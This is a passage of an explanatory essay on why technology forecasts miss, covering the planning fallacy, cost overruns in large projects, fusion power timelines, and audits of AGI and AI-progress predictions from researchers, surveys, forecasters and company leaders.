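The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's tendency to make optimistic plans even when they know that similar projects have run late. Kahneman's favourite example came from the 1970s, when he and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum and each guessed that it would take another 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish.

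Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took an average of 56 days, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. In a later study, the same researchers asked students for dates they were 99% sure of meeting, and 45% of the students met them.

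No funding depended on these students' answers, so this is good evidence that people can give dates that are much too early without any motive to deceive. When students thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and rarely about past projects. They also blamed earlier delays on one-off bad luck. The bias disappeared when the researchers made students connect their past experience to the current task.

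Fusion's record has some of the same features. The ITER Organization blamed part of its 2024 delay on the pandemic, and Helion blamed its early misses on slow fundraising. Cockcroft's outer limit of 50 years also proved too short, as did the students' worst-case estimates. But fusion's delay is proportionally longer. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, and stretching Cockcroft's 20-year estimate by the same factor gives 33 years, or fusion power in 1991. The cases also differ because students know what a finished thesis looks like, whereas nobody in 1958 had seen a fusion plant.

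The solar forecasts fit another of Buehler's findings, that people tended to overestimate how long somebody else would take. The IEA was observing the solar industry rather than building it, and it predicted slower growth than occurred. That is only one case, but it suggests asking whether the person giving a date is also doing the work.

### Large projects and reference classes

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, thinks honest optimism explains too little. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. The projects cost 28% more than forecast on average, and almost nine in ten went over. The overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg's group argued that honest forecasters would have learned from such consistent errors, and concluded that the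 forecasters were lying to get projects approved.

The data are good, but the inference is weaker than it looks. Buehler's students didn't learn from experience either, though they had nothing to gain from optimistic estimates. The transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau offered another explanation in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). If every planner makes an honest estimate, some too high and some too low, and a government builds whatever looks cheapest for its benefits, it will mostly pick projects whose costs were underestimated. The finished projects will then overrun on average even though nobody lied. The best direct evidence for lying comes from interviews by the American planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which forecasters described bosses and clients pressing them to change their numbers until a project looked worthwhile.

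Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, works whichever explanation is right. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, measures how far their results differed from their plans, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In 2004 Britain's transport department adopted his figures for rail projects. A planner who would accept an even chance of going over budget had to add 40% to the estimate, and one who would accept only a one-in-five chance had to add 57%.

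Fusion's record is a crude reference class for promised dates. TFTR took about 1.3 times as long to reach first plasma as the 1976 plan allowed. SPARC has already taken about 1.2 times as long as CFS's 2021 target implied, and it isn't finished. ITER's schedule for first plasma has grown to 2.8 times the original ten years, and NIF took almost four times as long as planned to reach ignition. The median of these four ratios is about two, which would move a plant announced in 2023 for 2028 to around 2033. This adjustment may be too small, because four famous machines are a poor sample and none of them is a power plant.

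The choice of reference class matters. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner give average cost overruns of 1% for solar power projects and 120% for nuclear power stations. They attribute much of the gap to solar farms being assembled from many identical parts, which gives builders plenty of practice. A company promising factory-made fusion machines will want investors to compare it with solar, but nuclear power stations are the safer comparison until it has built several machines.

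### Competition for money and attention

Sociologists of expectations study how promises affect a technology before it works. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues, describes how promises attract money and allies and help people coordinate their work. One of those colleagues, Harro van Lente, had earlier described how a promise becomes a requirement. Once funders accept that a technology is coming by some date, researchers have to work towards that date and find it harder to admit doubt.

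Competition makes this worse. Suppose two laboratories both expect to need 30 years, but one of them says 15. The honest laboratory loses out if the funder believes the claim, and also if the funder has learned to double every date, because its 30 years then looks like 60. Researchers can end up giving early dates just to be understood correctly. Those dates mislead the public, which doesn't know to double them, even if they deceive no expert.

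This account fits much of what has happened in fusion. For example, Helion's 2024 date for Polaris came with a funding round. But the evidence is mainly case studies, and people who sincerely expected early success would also raise money. A better test would compare people with the same knowledge and different incentives. Fusion companies do give earlier dates than the heads of public laboratories, but they are also building different machines, and people who expected fusion to take until 2060 would be unlikely to found a company.

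### Selection

Early dates can get the most attention even if everyone is honest. If 50 teams' private estimates of the time to success follow a bell curve with an average of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10 years, the most optimistic team will expect to succeed in about seven or eight years. With only ten teams, the earliest estimate would be about 15 years. The most optimistic team will find it easiest to attract investors and reporters, so a growing industry will produce earlier headline dates even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

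The press reports predictions selectively, as it did with Cockcroft's "twenty plus". Few people now remember Lewis Strauss's caution in 1955, because a cautious statement that proved right makes a dull anecdote. Muehlhauser found that people who write about forecasting are selective too, listing prescient forecasts if they think long-range forecasting works and embarrassing ones if they think it doesn't.

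Selection among predictions explains why the dates people hear are earlier than the dates experts expect. It can't explain the near dates in ITER's official schedule, because ITER has only one schedule, so there was nothing to select from. It also doesn't explain Musk's near dates, because the record of his predictions is almost complete.

### Steps that nobody had listed

A plan can also fail because it leaves something out. Suppose a forecaster knows of five remaining steps, each taking six years, and says that a technology is 30 years away. Suppose also that each step, once finished, has a probability *p* of revealing another step of the same length that nobody had expected. New steps can reveal further steps in turn, so the true expected wait is

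30 ÷ (1 − p).

If *p* is 0.5, the wait is 60 years. For a forecaster who counts only the known steps, the list shrinks by an average of half a step every six years, so the forecast horizon falls by three years over that time. The slip rate is 0.5, and in this model it always equals *p*. If every finished step reveals a new one, *p* is 1, and the technology stays thirty years away forever, even though the forecaster honestly reports every known problem.

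This explanation fits missed predictions of physics results better than missed construction dates. NIF's researchers, for instance, did not foresee how unevenly the fuel would collapse. Self-driving cars have had the same trouble, because engineers who have taught a car to handle ordinary traffic keep discovering rare situations it can't handle. Installing solar panels reveals few such surprises.

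Forecasters can't list steps they don't know about, but this excuse weakens each time their dates slip, because they can see that their earlier lists were too short and add an allowance. A forecaster whose dates have slipped by half a year per year (a rate of 0.5) for decades should by now be doubling the estimated wait.

### Telling honest error from strategy

These explanations overlap, and a long series of missed dates fits all of them. The best test would be to compare the date a speaker gives in public with the date the same person relies on in private, for example in an internal schedule, a bet or a contract with penalties. If the two match, the speaker was probably sincere, but if the private date is later, the public one was a target at best.

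Outsiders rarely see both a company's public predictions and what its people privately believe, but Tesla offers one of the clearest examples. In March 2021 the company's engineers met California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which asked about Elon Musk's claim that Tesla would reach full autonomy that year. According to the department's memo, later released under a public records request, one engineer said that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality" and Musk was extrapolating from recent rates of improvement. So the company knew of serious doubts while its chief executive was making confident predictions and it was selling the software to customers, some of whom later sued. But the memo doesn't show that Musk shared those doubts, and a sincere optimist would also extrapolate from good recent progress.

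The nearest equivalent in fusion is the timetable that ITER kept from 2013 to 2016 against its own reviewers' advice. ITER's managers almost certainly knew about the problem, but they needed the approval of seven members to change the dates. Historians could compare the official plans of earlier public programmes with laboratory correspondence. For private companies, they could use board papers, internal schedules and supply contracts like the one between Helion and Microsoft.

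## How have predictions about AGI and AI progress fared

AI researchers began predicting dates at about the same time as fusion researchers. In 1957, two years after Bhabha's speech in Geneva, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Predictions of when AI would match people at everything have been no more accurate. Yet over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's measurable abilities would improve.

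### Four famous predictions

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, has entries for four early claims that people often quote.

| Speaker | Year given | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | More likely than not, someone will build an ultraintelligent machine | End of the twentieth century |
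| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | Around 2010 |

None of these things happened in time. But Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study from the one on Kahn and Wiener, traced many early AI predictions to their sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon's sentence dates from 1960, so his deadline was really 1980. It comes from a passage about which jobs would be left for people, where Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work that requires adapting to rough surroundings and in some face-to-face services. He was still far too optimistic about machines, but he didn't predict that they would replace everyone.

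The Minsky quotation may not be genuine. It comes from a Life magazine article by Brad Darrach, and Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was capable of roaming the moon for months. The Archive's entry leaves out Minsky's denial. An auditor would do better to use Minsky's own written prediction from 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

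Good, a British mathematician, made two dated predictions from which we can calculate a slip rate. In 1962 he guessed that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the two events are close enough to compare, his predicted date moved back 16 years in eight years, a slip rate of 2. In the waiting-time model with *a* = 2, a forecaster who learns only that the technology hasn't arrived should postpone the date at the same rate. Good was unusual in stating a margin of error, but no such machine had arrived by 2004, the end of his range.

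Moravec, a roboticist, extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the brain's. According to the Archive's note on his entry, the hardware grew as he expected, but the abilities didn't follow.

### Was AI always overhyped?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first systematic study of AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, in 2012. They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed looked much like newer ones, and experts seemed to do no better than amateurs.

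Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, later traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that error. It suggests that many forecasters were guessing, or that people who expect to wait a century seldom publish a date. But it doesn't show that the newer dates are wrong. For example, a 2010 prediction of "15 to 25 years" refers to the period from 2025 to 2035, which hasn't ended.

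The sample was also narrow. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection, Muehlhauser counted five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (He gives 29 for the rest, which must be a slip for 19.) The contractors who assembled the original collection worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may have found the forecasts of people they already knew about.

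Muehlhauser also questioned the popular story that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines within twenty years since the 1950s. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and even then it was far from universal. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, while funding was still plentiful, to warn colleagues against overclaiming. For the two decades after 1971, the collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI.

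For long stretches hardly anybody predicted that AGI was near, so "they have always said that" is a poor argument against a current AGI date. But the early failed predictions show that even the people who knew the field best could be wrong by decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and her colleagues have since asked AI researchers the same questions several times, which avoids having to search for quotations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes the 2023 survey. The dates below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

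| Survey | Respondents | Machines outperform humans at every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

For the first event, the date barely moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in about one year, a slip rate of about −13. For full automation, the date moved 28 years later, then 48 years closer. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys, though Grace's group also widened the pool from two publication venues to six, so different people were answering.

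No forecaster's knowledge justifies moving a forecast by 48 years in a single year. A date like 2116 also depends partly on the statistical method. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts had to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement.

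Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same event can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the drop from 2060 to 2047. Grace's group used the same framings each time, so framing doesn't explain the drop, but it does make the 2047 figure less certain. The 69-year gap between the two events mostly shows that people answer differently when asked about occupations instead of tasks, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Sarma and colleagues instead explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions.

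The researchers did better on specific achievements, at least at first. In 2016 they also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those predictions with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall, with some milestones arriving early and others late.

AI researchers did much worse at predicting progress in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand of them answered a new survey, and their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds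 of other open problems. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Musk's dates

Marcus's criticism of Elon Musk is better supported. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared the two statements and described the second as the first with a later date. On that reading, the date moved two years in about 2.4 years, a slip rate of 0.8, the same as for Musk's self-driving car predictions.

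The two claims differ, though. The later one leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires superhuman performance at every digital task. The earlier one only requires AI to be smarter than any one person. An auditor should grade the 2024 claim as a miss and treat the 2026 claim as a new one, since no system at the end of 2025 was smarter in general than every individual human.

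The rest of Musk's April 2024 statement allows a cleaner comparison. He guessed that AI in total would probably exceed all humans in five years, or in 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he was "100%" sure of 2030. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, or around 2031, according to a summary in SmokingJoe's forum post *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Over a little more than two years, the predicted date moved later by the same amount, a slip rate of 1.

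The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, made the July claim harder to follow because it could refer to one person's intelligence or everybody's. If it meant one person's, Musk would have postponed his 2025 date by six years. In September he said that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). That was up to a year later than the date he had given for digital work a few weeks earlier.

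### The AI 2027 forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Unusually, they keep revising their dates in public and explaining why. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. They presented this as the most likely course of events, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later.

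| | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Both men's dates slipped at a rate of about 2 during 2025, then moved earlier at a rate of about −6 in the first quarter of 2026. They also changed the event they were forecasting, from a superhuman coder in the first column to an "automated coder" in the others. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. That is slightly easier to achieve, so the real slip in 2025 was somewhat larger than the table shows.

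Some coverage kept repeating the January dates after April, so readers could easily have believed that the authors were still moving their forecast later. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious estimate to the original project, traces both changes. FutureSearch moved its own date from 2032 to 2031 at the same time.

The reasons for the April revision appear in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The authors rely heavily on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates a software task by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

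waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In April 2026 the longest horizon was about 1.5 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, the old estimates imply a wait of 5.5 × log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.5), or 66 months, and the new ones imply 4 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5), or 42 months. Most of the two-year reduction comes from the faster doubling. The full model also allows progress to speed up, so its dates are earlier than this calculation suggests.

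The faster doubling time came from new measurements, which are a good reason to change a forecast. The lower requirement is harder to check. Kokotajlo reduced it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, and nobody knows how long an automated coder's horizon needs to be.

Later in 2026 the authors moved their dates slightly earlier again and clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had always assumed this, but their published material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. An auditor should now treat the dates as conditional on that assumption.

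### Dated goals at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Whether he was right by the end of that period, in September 2025, depends on whose code is counted. By that autumn Amodei was saying the figure was true within Anthropic. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that the claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic' when the timeline expired". A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of expired forecasts, thought Amodei was probably wrong but wouldn't have been surprised if the true share was pretty high.

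Amodei didn't name a company, so "the code" most naturally means code in general, and on that reading his prediction was wrong. The narrower claim, about one company's code, would still have been remarkable if he had made it in March, when few outsiders expected any company to be close to 90%. An auditor could grade both readings, as long as the narrower one doesn't replace the general one.

The deadlines for Amodei's other forecasts have not yet passed, including the one for his January 2025 forecast of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be doing most of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* reports this forecast as a claim that AI "would replace" most of that work. This wording omits "might" and could lead a reader to look for lost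 jobs rather than tasks done by AI.

OpenAI met the first of two dates it gave for automating AI research. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company kept its date for the full researcher, so that goal has a slip rate of 0 over its first eleven months.

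Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Much of the evidence concerned how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday (Fortune, 2026), and the median researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them. These figures strongly suggest that the agents are of some use, since researchers could have used the computing power for other things. But they don't show how often an agent finishes a task of several days, which an outsider would need to know to confirm the result.

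### Grading recent forecasts

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

The results varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' own model but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published. These two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

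The result also depends on how the authors combined the measures. A simple average over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and this produced a headline figure less favorable to them. When they graded their predictions again in 2026, they put the pace at 70 to 90%. The two results aren't fully comparable, because by then they had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly.

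Forecasts are easier to compare in a survey, where everyone answers the same questions, than in scenarios, whose authors choose what to predict. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
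| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

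These forecasters were mostly enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but correcting it wouldn't have closed the gap, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and many of them assumed it would double or triple.

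Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared how several groups' forecasts fared over the following 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

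Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because he had been accused of believing company hype. But he published the forecasts he got wrong, and other forecasters have reported the same error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by December. By early March, a new model had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the early evidence against her forecast was weaker than it appears from the 12-hour figure alone.

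In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked three groups to predict the longest 80% horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened. The superforecasters now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, perhaps because they had learned from their past misses.

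According to Todd, only the leaders of AI companies predicted overly fast progress overall, and only slightly. He suggests that things they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Those delays are short, but they mean that events took up to three times as long as predicted. If the same factor applied to a five-year forecast, the event could arrive ten years late.

### Why the audits disagree

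The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression from Todd. In August 2026 the Ledger contained 12 forecasts and had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Amodei's claim about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and a 2016 remark about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

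The sample is tiny, with one success in five forecasts. If the forecasts were random draws from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 72%. The sample also isn't random, because the Ledger's stated aim is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". Loud predictions tend to give early dates, for the same reasons that people hear about the most optimistic of 50 fusion teams. A median forecast of 2054 for a major mathematical result attracts no headlines, so a list of loud claims is likely to leave out the forecasts that were too late by the widest margins.

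The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has an even stronger selection bias, because it lists only open claims and false ones. Its success rate would be zero however good AI forecasters were, so it is useful for finding old claims to check but not for calculating statistics. Some of its verdicts are also doubtful. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task taking less than a second "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, but the Archive added one, 2021, and marked him wrong.

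Even for its one hit, the Ledger loses information by reducing a probability to a yes or a no. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with forecasting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, in a bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% or more, against Christiano's 8%. He deserves credit for the higher estimate, but he hadn't said that AI would win.

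The audits also disagree because some grade end states and others grade milestones. As with fusion, a predicted date for an end state can't be shown to be too late until the event happens, so a list of expired AGI dates will consist of predictions that were too optimistic. Benchmark predictions can already be shown to be too pessimistic, because AI has reached many of the levels that people thought were years away. So Todd and the Ledger can both be right. AI advanced faster than most informed people expected, but it didn't do what the boldest company leaders said it would do by 2025.

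Audits also differ in whether they measure AI's capabilities or its economic effects. Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence that his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021. The figures also begin two years before he spoke. Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry. Todd thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, but he also says that, as he and most forecasters expected, large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared.

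Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, focuses his criticism on the gap between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon (the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability) of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about nine minutes. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

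This seriously challenges forecasts built on time horizons, including AI 2027's. It also affects how to judge OpenAI's research intern, because a system can complete some tasks that last several days and still fail too often, even on short ones, to reach an 80% success rate.

However, part of the gap may exist because benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, while researchers can't remove them from their own work. If 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible, AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at all the rest. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead of the other two. A fair test would give skilled people a sample of the same tasks and measure how often they succeed.

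## How far does the comparison between fusion and AGI hold?

People often cite fusion's record as a reason to doubt near dates for AGI. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay five to ten years away, "like nuclear fusion", and World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applies the joke about a technology that is always twenty years away to both fusion and AGI. The joke is wrong about recent AGI forecasts. It implies a slip rate of 1, meaning that the predicted date moves one year later with each year that passes, but according to the passage Chambers quotes in support, AGI timelines "have compressed", which means a lower rate. Fusion's record does offer a better argument for doubting near dates.

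### The argument and its premises

Since the 1950s, people who build fusion machines or raise money for them have predicted that fusion power would arrive soon, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. The people who give the earliest dates for AGI also build the technology and need investors to believe in it, so their predictions deserve less weight.

The argument assumes that fusion insiders with a stake gave dates that were too early, and that AGI insiders have a similar stake. The first premise is largely true, though some of those dates depended on funding that never came. As for the second, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at an event announcing an investment in AI infrastructure. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him and argues that the term "AGI" is vague in ways that suit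 the people raising money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) attributes shifting AGI dates partly to funding cycles and competition. Neither work measures how much these pressures change the dates, and the pressures can't be the whole explanation, because academics with nothing to sell have moved their dates earlier too.

The record is mixed on whether predicted dates for AGI keep slipping, as some people say they do. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Fifteen years later Hassabis, another co-founder, gave a window that starts in 2028. The two men may mean different things by AGI, and both could be wrong.

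The third premise, which people seldom state, is that whatever delayed fusion will also delay AGI. Without this premise, the argument justifies giving insiders' dates less weight, but not moving them later.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years, and that a company head would announce a near date 90% of the time if AGI were that close and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the listener's estimate to about 27%. The same announcement from a disinterested expert, who would make it 90% of the time if AGI were that close but only 15% of the time if it weren't, would raise the estimate to 60%. The company head's incentives make the announcement much weaker evidence, but they don't reduce the estimate below 20%. For that, the listener needs a reason to think that AGI itself is hard in the way fusion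 was.

### Progress and the speed of feedback

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles published values of the triple product (density times temperature times confinement time), including these for tokamaks.

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Multiple of T-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
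| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6,000 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 |
| JET, Europe | 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 |
| ITER, projected | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1995, the record doubled about every 20 months. No later tokamak in the collection has beaten TFTR. If ITER reaches its projected value on time, the record will have doubled only about three times in the 44 years after 1995.

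The triple product exaggerates the decline at JET, because JET's operators were aiming for long pulses in 2023 and set a record for total fusion energy. Unusually hot plasma also raised TFTR's figure a lot, and JET achieved a higher Q in 1997 with a lower triple product. But the slowdown is real, and *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021) also places it after the 1990s.

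The main cause was a lack of new machines. TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 all started up between 1982 and 1985. The US government then cancelled three proposed successors to TFTR, in 1990, 1991 and 1996, according to Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). ITER plans to start research in 2034, about half a century after TFTR, JET and JT-60 started up. Laser fusion researchers, who already had a powerful enough machine in NIF, raised its gain from 1.5 in December 2022 to 4.13 in April 2025.

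AI has improved faster than fusion, with each field judged by its own measures. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is roughly a 1,200-fold gain in six years. Fusion at its fastest would have needed more than 17 years to match it. The comparison is rough because the units are unrelated and critics doubt that time horizons reflect real work.

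A short doubling time can also make a technology that barely works look better than it is. Even in its best decades, fusion improved slowly compared with early radio and fission. The Institute for Progress points out that Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio about 370,000-fold in seven years, and that the power of fission reactors rose 20-million-fold between 1942 and 1954.

Fusion researchers get some feedback quickly. TAE, for example, runs about 50 experiments a day on its current machine (TAE, 2026). But ITER describes fusion data as scarce and expensive compared with the text, images and code that AI systems learn from, and some questions can only be answered with a bigger machine. AI companies, by contrast, replace their best models every few months.

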